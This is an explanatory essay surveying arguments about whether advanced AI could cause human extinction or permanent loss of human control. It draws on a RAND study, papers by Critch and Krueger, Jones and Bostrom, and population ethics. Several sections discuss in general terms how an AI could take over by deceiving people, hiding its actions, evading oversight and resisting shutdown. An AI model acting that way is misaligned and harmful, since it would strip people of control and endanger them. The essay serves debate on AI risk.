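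Critch and Krueger also compare an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. This comparison is weak, because nobody generates AI systems arbitrarily. Developers choose what to train them on, test them and reject many of the results. Most ways of assembling a car's parts produce something that won't drive, but you can't infer from this whether the next car off a production line will work. Prepotent AI would also start with a planet on which humans already live, so to make it uninhabitable, the AI would have to destroy conditions for life that a random planet would never have had.

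Selection protects people only from faults that they can detect, though. Industrial chemists chose the refrigerants that later damaged the ozone layer partly because they weren't flammable or toxic. Nobody discovered the danger until 1973, decades after the refrigerants came into use, and governments agreed on a treaty to ban them 14 years later. The treaty, which Critch and Krueger mention as a success for international cooperation, worked because people could still stop making the refrigerants. By definition, people could not stop a prepotent AI, so they would have to find any hidden fault before the system became prepotent.

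Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on the kinds of AI people would build and how much effort they put into safety, but decline to say how much effort would be enough. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow, catastrophic failures are normal in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. Research on "highly reliable organizations" suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without an accident, but AI that nobody could ever turn off would have to stay safe for longer than that.

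### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat" to humanity, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Michael Vermeer describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

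They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the atmosphere than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, suggests today's arsenals could perhaps kill half of humanity, mostly through famine in a nuclear winter. A CNN article carried by Scripps News in September 2026 describes nuclear weapons as "generally understood" to be capable of killing everyone, but cites no calculation.

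The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the RAND team also judged it impossible "at present" for an AI system to launch the weapons, because of strict safeguards in the systems that control them. The team added that this might change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. Governments can change these institutional arrangements, whereas the number of people outside the reach of the explosions depends on geography and physics.

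Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 2 million to leave fewer than 4,000 survivors. Walsh doubts that any virus could come close to that death rate, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. The RAND team nevertheless thought it probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it reached. The main difficulty would be reaching everyone, since some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI system would have to find these people and kill them another way.

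The team thinks ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But factories can mass-produce other greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. To release that much, an AI system would have to organise the production and hide it from international monitoring.

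If this calculation is right, the greenhouse-gas scenario shows that AI could physically cause human extinction. The obstacles Vermeer describes are inspectors and governments, not laws of nature. A pathogen might leave a few survivors, but a planet too hot to live on has no refuges. The team's hypothesis holds only because of the word "conclusively". The team did not show that an AI system could get past the inspectors, so nobody has described a threat that is certain to succeed.

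The greenhouse-gas scenario doesn't depend on AI, as people could release the gases too. Vermeer himself remarks that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. But human conspirators would need to breathe, eat and stay cool while they carried out the plan, and their organisation would probably fall apart along with the rest of society. Machines that could maintain themselves would not have this problem. The RAND team's list of what an AI system would need in order to cause extinction includes this kind of independence:

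- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch missiles;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without human support, because someone or something would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. They thought someone could plausibly create AI with all of them, perhaps by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could kill everyone one day, which is far from what the team set out to show.

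The first item on the list conflicts with the human fragility argument, in which extinction is a side effect. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is believable for those scenarios, in which an AI system turns existing weapons or factories against people. But Critch and Krueger are considering a much later stage, when machines have already transformed the planet at least as much as humanity has. A study of deliberate attacks can't rule out accidental extinction at that stage.

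### Dependence on human labour

AI depends on people to mine metals, ship parts, build power stations and chip factories, and lay internet cables. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop and the data centres that run AI would shut down. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their case against worrying about extinction mainly on this dependence. They expect a superintelligent system to recognise it and protect humanity, just as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. They concede that a system might decide to get rid of humans if machines ran the whole supply chain. But they think full automation is a long way off, and that each major step towards it would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

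The comparison with plants is less reassuring than it may seem, because people protect enough plants to meet their own needs but clear whole forests when they want the land for something else. An AI system that needed 100 million human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to keep the other 7.9 billion people alive or to let the workers make their own decisions. The argument also assumes that the system plans ahead. Viruses often kill the hosts they depend on, and a machine that replicated without planning might kill the people it depended on.

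Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their counterexample is the Late Devonian period, when land plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Many scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example refutes a simple link between intelligence and survival, but it supports Critch and Krueger's argument, because plants with no plan or hostility altered the conditions that other species needed, and nothing could stop them from spreading.

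Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI "as it stands", since AI gets its resources from people, cannot physically hunt them and affects the climate only as much as people let it. They are right about today's AI systems, but all three points depend on people continuing to do the physical work, so all three would weaken as machines took over more of it.

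In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) try to make such comparisons more exact by taking three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Two species can be partners in one environment and rivals in another, and the same might be true of AI systems and people. While AI systems need human labour, more people may mean more data centres. Once robots do the work, human labour no longer helps AI systems, but people still occupy land and use energy.

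How soon robots could take over the work is uncertain. Richards and colleagues argue that robotics will keep lagging behind software because physical machines can't be copied almost instantly, as programs can. Scripps News reports that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling the humanoid robot Optimus to consumers. In the same article, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that the danger comes once robots can build the factories and energy supply needed to make more robots, and that the point of no return would pass unnoticed.

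An AI system might not need to build the robots itself. Companies might make millions of them for commercial reasons, and a hostile AI might then take them over. A separate RAND paper warns that such robots might be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also predicts that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most contexts, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. The lack of robots makes extinction by AI harder today, but it's an engineering problem rather than a physical limit.

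### Obstacles in the physical world

An AI's plan, however good, would still have to work in the physical world. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN in the article carried by Scripps News that designing a pathogen is much easier than making one. He compares making one to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. If it were easy, he says, developing new drugs would be easy too. He adds that anyone can find designs for chemical weapons online, but few people make the weapons because governments control the supply chains.

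Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, replies that an AI system could trick people into doing the laboratory work, since many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. This answers the objection that software can't do physical work, but not Xing's point about difficulty, because the people the AI tricked would run into the same technical problems. Drug companies overcome similar problems often enough to stay in business, though, and an AI system that was better at biology than any human might fail less often than they do. The difficulties Xing describes therefore make extinction by pathogen less probable, but not physically impossible.

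Computer security raises a similar dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. She points out that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, could get in only if someone carried it in on a USB drive. In CNA, Walsh cites the same worm to show that a system can be vulnerable even when it's offline. Both are right, because isolation forces an attacker to find someone to carry the malware in, and sometimes the attacker can.

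Walsh also thinks that stories about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Walsh replies that the factories would need planning permission, that opponents would go to court, and that activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. If a court order can stop an AI system, the system isn't unstoppable, so it isn't prepotent and the human fragility argument doesn't apply to it. But courts depend on officials and police to carry out their orders, so a system with enough social acumen, or enough robots, might be able to ignore those orders.

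Soares considers all these details irrelevant. He worries about an AI that would not need to steal nuclear weapons because it could develop its own, or something more advanced, from almost nothing. Khlaaf objects in Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and Xing calls appeals to unfathomable intelligence "handwaving". Their objection is reasonable, since no evidence about laboratories or robots could count against the claim that a machine can do anything. But a survey of known methods can't rule out unknown ones, just as people in 1900 could not have listed the weapons of 1950. The case for physical possibility doesn't need unknown methods, because the greenhouse-gas scenario relies only on known chemistry. Anyone who claims that extinction is likely needs a stronger argument than "it would think of something".

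### Why loss of control requires less than extinction

An AI system could take control of humanity without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and campaigns about such risks, makes this its main criticism of the RAND team in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The same proportion of today's world population would be about 1 million people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would kill nearly 8,000 times as many and still not cause extinction.

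The Dutch example shows that conquerors don't have to kill most of a population, but it's a poor guide to how many deaths an AI takeover would involve. The Dutch faced an army that had already invaded, and they surrendered when Germany threatened to bomb other cities. An AI system without soldiers or robots would have more trouble occupying a country. The Dutch also regained their freedom within five years because other countries' armies defeated Germany. Human disempowerment would be permanent only if no one outside the AI's control could defeat it.

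A reader defended the RAND team by pointing out that it had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. That is fair, since the team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it could take control. But the two questions are connected. In its reply to readers, the Observatory argues that an AI system that had permanently taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Survivors hiding on an island might outlast a single epidemic, but they probably couldn't evade unstoppable machines that searched for centuries.

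Critch and Krueger put the events in the same order. By their definitions, AI that makes the planet unsurvivable must also be prepotent, so people lose the ability to stop the change no later than they lose the ability to survive it. The gap could be long. In the overheating example, if the machines' energy use doubled every ten years, people might live for a century after their last chance to turn the machines off.

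Disempowerment also has fewer requirements than extinction on the RAND team's list. An AI system would still need control over important physical systems and the ability to persuade and deceive people. It wouldn't need the objective of causing extinction, and at first it wouldn't need to manage without human labour, because people could keep running the mines and power stations. The dependence on human labour that Richards and colleagues describe is therefore a much better safeguard against extinction than against loss of control.

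Current systems don't meet even this lower threshold. They can't cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways that resemble what researchers fear. None of these abilities seems to violate any law of nature, since human spies and rebels have shown all of them to some degree.

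Permanent control is harder to achieve than a takeover. AI that relied on human labour, for example to run power stations, would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage. It might prevent these for a while through surveillance or persuasion, but it would probably have to automate the work eventually to make its control secure. Unlike extinction, disempowerment lasts only as long as the machinery that enforces it, and if that machinery broke down after 500 years, the surviving humans could take charge again.

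## What is at stake for people alive now

If advanced AI killed everyone, about 8 billion people would die. Those deaths alone would make the outcome "very important" in Critch and Krueger's sense, whatever one thinks about the generations who would never be born. It is harder to say how much people alive now should give up to make this slightly less likely. Governments already face this kind of question about road safety and air pollution, and economists have applied the methods used there to AI.

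### The cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They are addressing people who think future generations matter enormously and want governments to act accordingly, and they argue that voters would never accept the sacrifices this view seems to require. Policy based on cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use, would require much smaller sacrifices, and they think it would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

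The analysis puts a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the "value of a statistical life" is $13 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and the extra pay they receive in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

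Suppose a safety programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. In a country of 340 million people, it prevents 340,000 deaths on average. If a statistical life is worth $13 million, the programme is worth about $4.4 trillion, or $13,000 per person.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They consider any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, including nuclear wars and pandemics, so they give each American a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. They use the lowest official value, $7 million, and discount the benefits at 7% a year for ten years. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $646 billion. They estimate that a long list of measures, including prototype vaccines, AI safety research and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. About 80% of the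 benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. On the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the claim that these measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say only that this is a small reduction, since the measures would have to prevent a catastrophe in just one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. There is no record of past catastrophes to check this against. But most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they estimate that work on AI safety and governance would cost up to $10 billion. On their cautious figures, that work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

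However, an argument limited to living people gives extinction no special importance. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. An AI takeover that killed nobody would not count as a loss if we measured only deaths, even if humans never regained control. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save hardly anyone alive now, so cost-benefit analysis would justify them only if citizens were willing to pay for them on moral grounds. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

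### Very large losses

The value of a statistical life is estimated from studies of small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and it can mislead when the risk is much larger. At $13 million per life, removing a 10% risk of death would be worth $1.3 million to each person, which is more than most people could pay. The total for the United States would be about 15 times its annual GDP. People first give up the spending they need least, so each additional dollar is harder to give up, and they would pay less for a large reduction in risk than this multiplication implies. For a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, the error is probably modest, since many households could pay $13,000 per person over a decade.

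The figure could also be too low. People who take a dangerous job expect their families to survive them. They might pay much more to avoid a risk that their children would share, and they would have no reason to save the money for their heirs. The calculation also treats a 0.1% chance that all 340 million Americans die as no worse than the certain deaths of 340,000. Anyone who thinks losing a whole society is worse than the sum of the individual deaths should put a higher value on preventing it.

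### Jones's model of safety spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models how much people should spend on making AI safer, allowing for the fact that each further dollar is harder to give up. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

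In the model, a person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and cares nothing about future generations. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V/(u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk itself. The last term is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption. It is about 180, because that life is valued at $10 million and an average American consumes $56,000 a year. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the product is 1.8%, which Jones takes as a rough lower bound on the share of GDP to spend.

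Jones then assumes more specifically that the risk is 1% over a decade, that no amount of spending can remove more than half of it, and that spending one whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. With these values, he calculates that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. In the published version, he concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The exceptions are mainly those in which the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

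The 15.8% figure does not seem to follow from these assumptions. Spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to count ten years of forgone consumption as if it were one, which understates the sacrifice about tenfold. The 1.8% therefore seems to be a share of one year's consumption, not of every year's.

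A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether spending could lower the risk by that much. Jones says in a Stanford article (Gilson 2026) that he can't give the exact amount to spend.

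### How much risk economic growth could justify

The spending model takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when a society should stop using AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. If people use the AI for T years, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk of extinction. They should keep using it until

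v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c)

The function u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from consuming a little more. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that a year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 and that average annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Using it for another year raises consumption by 10%. It also creates a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should continue. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should stop immediately.

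Even at a 1% risk they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. A higher γ means that each further gain adds less to welfare. Jones gets these results for an annual risk of 1%:

| γ | Increase in consumption | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
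|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

People should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. If γ is 2, and today's consumption counts as 1, welfare is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth could justify a risk of extinction above 1 in 7. A γ of 1 is more plausible if you think a 55-fold increase in income would transform most people's lives, and a γ of 2 if you think people in rich countries already have most of what matters. People in poor countries have more to gain from growth, so they might reasonably accept risks that richer people would reject.

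Jones calls his annual risks "completely made up" and doesn't claim to show how much risk is acceptable in practice. His model also compares AI-driven growth with no growth. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary economic growth and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks, as one would expect if people will become richer anyway. Strictly, Jones's model extends beyond people alive now, since it assumes that the population consumes the same amount forever. But the number of people and the weight given to the future multiply the costs and benefits equally, so they don't affect how much risk the model finds acceptable.

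Jones finds an important exception when AI helps people live longer. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and years of life are also what extinction would take away. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, people who valued each year equally would gain from using it at any extinction risk below 50%, because their life expectancy would rise.

### The cost of delay

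In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this point into an argument against waiting too long. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure ageing and most of the diseases that kill them. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

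In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone faces the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

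The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. Bostrom also considers better quality of life and a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. Combining them, launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − q₀(m₁ + ρ)/(q₁(m₀ + ρ))

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after the launch, q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, and ρ is the discount rate. This gives the following thresholds:

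| Life expectancy after launch | Quality of life | Discount rate | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | unchanged | none | 97% |
| 1,400 years | doubled | 3% | 72% |
| 1,400 years | unchanged | 3% | 44% |
| 60 years | unchanged | none | 33% |
| 60 years | unchanged | 3% | 15% |

The 97% figure holds only if AI extends life by more than a millennium, people care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year, and a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. To allow for this, he uses a curvature of 0.26, which plays the same role for years of life as γ does for consumption. Applying this value to the simplest model lowers the threshold only to 93%. A curvature of 0.75 would lower it to 59%.

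Delaying the launch might give safety research time to reduce the risk, so Bostrom calculates how long to wait. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, and years of life count equally whenever they come, he finds that people should launch immediately at an initial risk of 5%, wait eight months at 20%, and wait more than nine years at 50%. A long wait is unnecessary if research progresses very fast, and waiting is less worthwhile if it progresses very slowly. He expects progress to be fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

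These waiting times are probably too short when the risk is moderate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual figure is about 0.8%, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still fairly young and will die decades from now. A short delay therefore means about a third as many deaths as he assumes. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile under his formula only if the risk is above about 19%. With the actual death rate, the threshold is about 6%.

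Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, while those who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. In an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to accept, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. He also concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers could respond by launching sooner.

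Critics object to both Bostrom's conclusion and his method. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more to gain from haste than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accused Bostrom of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and predicted that people would quote him in favour of acceleration anyway. The reader argued that people want more than long lives for themselves, for instance that their children be happy and that the world not end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's perspective as a complete ethical view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

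Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive research underground or into military programmes, or come so early that people would refuse to pause again when it mattered. He also accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would make a much longer wait reasonable. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that building superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy, but in the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he calls it "plausible". The weaker word is easier to defend, since nobody knows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or how long the cure would take to reach everyone.

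### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

AI already harms people, for example when a biased system unfairly refuses them a job or a loan. Some critics think that warnings about extinction draw attention away from such harms. According to an article in The Wire Science, the people who build and profit from AI are leading the calls to worry about its existential risk. The article suggests that one reason is that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from them than dealing with the harm their products already do.

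Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks, whichever headlines they read.

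Worrying about one AI risk therefore does not reduce worry about another, at least over a few minutes. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured what members of the public said after reading a few headlines. A person can worry about two risks at once more easily than a parliament with limited time or a foundation with limited money can act on both. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether years of talk about extinction affect what legislators, journalists and funders do, or whether companies use such talk to avoid regulation.

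Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate the threat to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to reduce the risk of extinction may gain more support by talking about harms that people can already see.

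## The value of future generations and the disputes over it

If AI killed 99% of humanity, the survivors might rebuild, and their descendants could live for as long as the Earth stays habitable. If it killed everyone, there would be no descendants. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used a comparison like this to argue that the destruction of humanity would be "much worse than most people think". He described three outcomes:

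- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population;
- a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Almost everyone would rank peace as better than a war that kills 99% of people, and that war as better than one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is "very much greater".

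Parfit's argument depends on the people who would have lived later. If we count only deaths, his claim is false, because killing everyone rather than 99% of people adds only 1% of the population to the toll. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, but civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, which would be a fraction of a second if that whole possible history lasted a day.

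Parfit seems to have been right about what most people think. The Psychologist describes a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public variations on his comparison. One group compared no catastrophe with catastrophes that killed 80% and 100% of people. Less than a quarter of the group thought the difference between 80% and 100% was larger than the difference between no catastrophe and 80%. These were first reactions, and people may answer differently after thinking about the next billion years.

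Bostrom quantified the argument in 2013. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each of them lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live in total, more than a million for each person alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, then does as much good as saving 100 million lives. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative. The numbers become far larger if people settle other star systems or live as computer emulations.

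These calculations rely on two assumptions that philosophers dispute. The first is that it is a loss if people who could have had good lives never exist. The second is that if humanity survives the danger it faces now, it will survive nearly everything else.

### Whether more good lives make the world better

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare, adding up everyone's good and bad experiences. An extra happy life then always improves the world, other things equal, and extinction is a loss on the scale Bostrom describes. *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, a dialogue on the blog Cold Takes, supports this view by imagining everyone who exists or ever could exist standing together in one place. More than 99.999% of them are "potential people", so it seems odd to care only about the few who happen to be alive. But this argument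 assumes what it has to prove, because it treats potential people as if they already existed, and if they never exist, nobody misses out.

The total view also implies that a world of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a world of people with wonderful lives, if its population is large enough. Parfit couldn't accept this and named it the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while 10 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 10 trillion. Judging worlds by average welfare avoids this conclusion, but it implies that adding people who live in torment would improve a world where everyone else suffers even more. Parfit hoped to find a "Theory X" that avoided all such problems, but admitted that he had failed.

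People can reject the total view and still have a reason to oppose extinction. Parfit pointed out that those who see little value in the mere sum of happiness might agree with him because they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries. This argument doesn't lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, because it doesn't treat more people as a good in itself. It also doesn't support Bostrom's arithmetic, since doubling the number of people who ever live might not double the greatest achievements.

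Owen Clifton raises another problem for the utilitarian account in a paper on extinction that Queen's University has summarised. Most people think it would matter terribly to lose a utopian future, but not a dystopian one. Yet a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a small utopia. If so, something other than the sum of happiness must explain why extinction is bad, and Clifton considers whether the value of rational activity could explain it.

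Many people deny that adding happy lives improves the world. Their slogan is that we have reason to make people happy, but not to make happy people. On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If everyone freely decided not to have children and the last generation died peacefully of old age, nobody would be worse off, so on this view nothing bad would have happened.

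This is one of what Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls "equivalence views", which hold that how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it happens. Suppose one disaster kills all 8 billion people in a world of 8 billion, and another kills 8 billion in a world of 9 billion. An equivalence view treats the two as equally bad if the victims suffer and lose equally. "Further-loss views", such as Parfit's, also count what humanity loses by no longer existing.

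The main objection to strict person-affecting views is the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses a cheap energy policy over a safer, more expensive one, and three centuries later the cheap policy causes an accident that kills thousands. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living despite ending early, the cheap policy wasn't worse for them. A strict person-affecting view implies that the policy did nothing bad. In a talk, Parfit called implications like this "clearly false" and a decisive reason to reject such views.

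Parfit is probably right about the energy policy, but the example doesn't show that extinction is bad. People exist in the future under both of the government's options, and under the cheap policy some of them die in an accident. Someone could think we should make the future go well for whoever lives in it, without thinking that anyone has to live in it. The non-identity problem leads to Parfit's view of extinction only if we also accept that the absence of good lives is itself bad.

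That step is difficult to avoid, though, a problem the philosopher John Broome has pressed. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with a fairly good life, or the same child with a very good life. If adding either life leaves the world exactly as good as before, the two lives must be equally good additions. But the very good life is clearly the better addition, since it is better for the child. A defender can reply that the world with the child is neither better nor worse than the world without, nor exactly as good, just as a great novelist may be neither better nor worse than a great composer. If so, extinction and survival may also be impossible to rank.

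A weaker person-affecting view gives some value to creating happy people, but less than to helping people who will exist anyway. If a potential life counts for a thousandth as much as an existing one, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ potential lives count as much as 10¹³ existing ones, more than a thousand times the present population. So a compromise between Parfit and his critics still supports Parfit's conclusion, unless the discount is enormous or the future is much shorter than Bostrom supposes.

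### Miserable lives

Most people think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in constant agony, because of what the child would suffer. Few think it would be wrong not to have a child who would be happy. This pair of beliefs, known as the asymmetry, has a surprising implication for the long-term future. Suppose that one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people has a miserable life. If miserable lives count against a future and happy ones don't count in its favour, those 10¹³ miserable lives would make extinction better than survival.

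Roberts (2025) explains in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that antinatalists go further and hold that humanity is obliged to choose extinction even if the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. She compares this with the case of a third child she could have had but didn't. People can think she did nothing wrong by stopping at two without thinking it would have been wrong to have a third.

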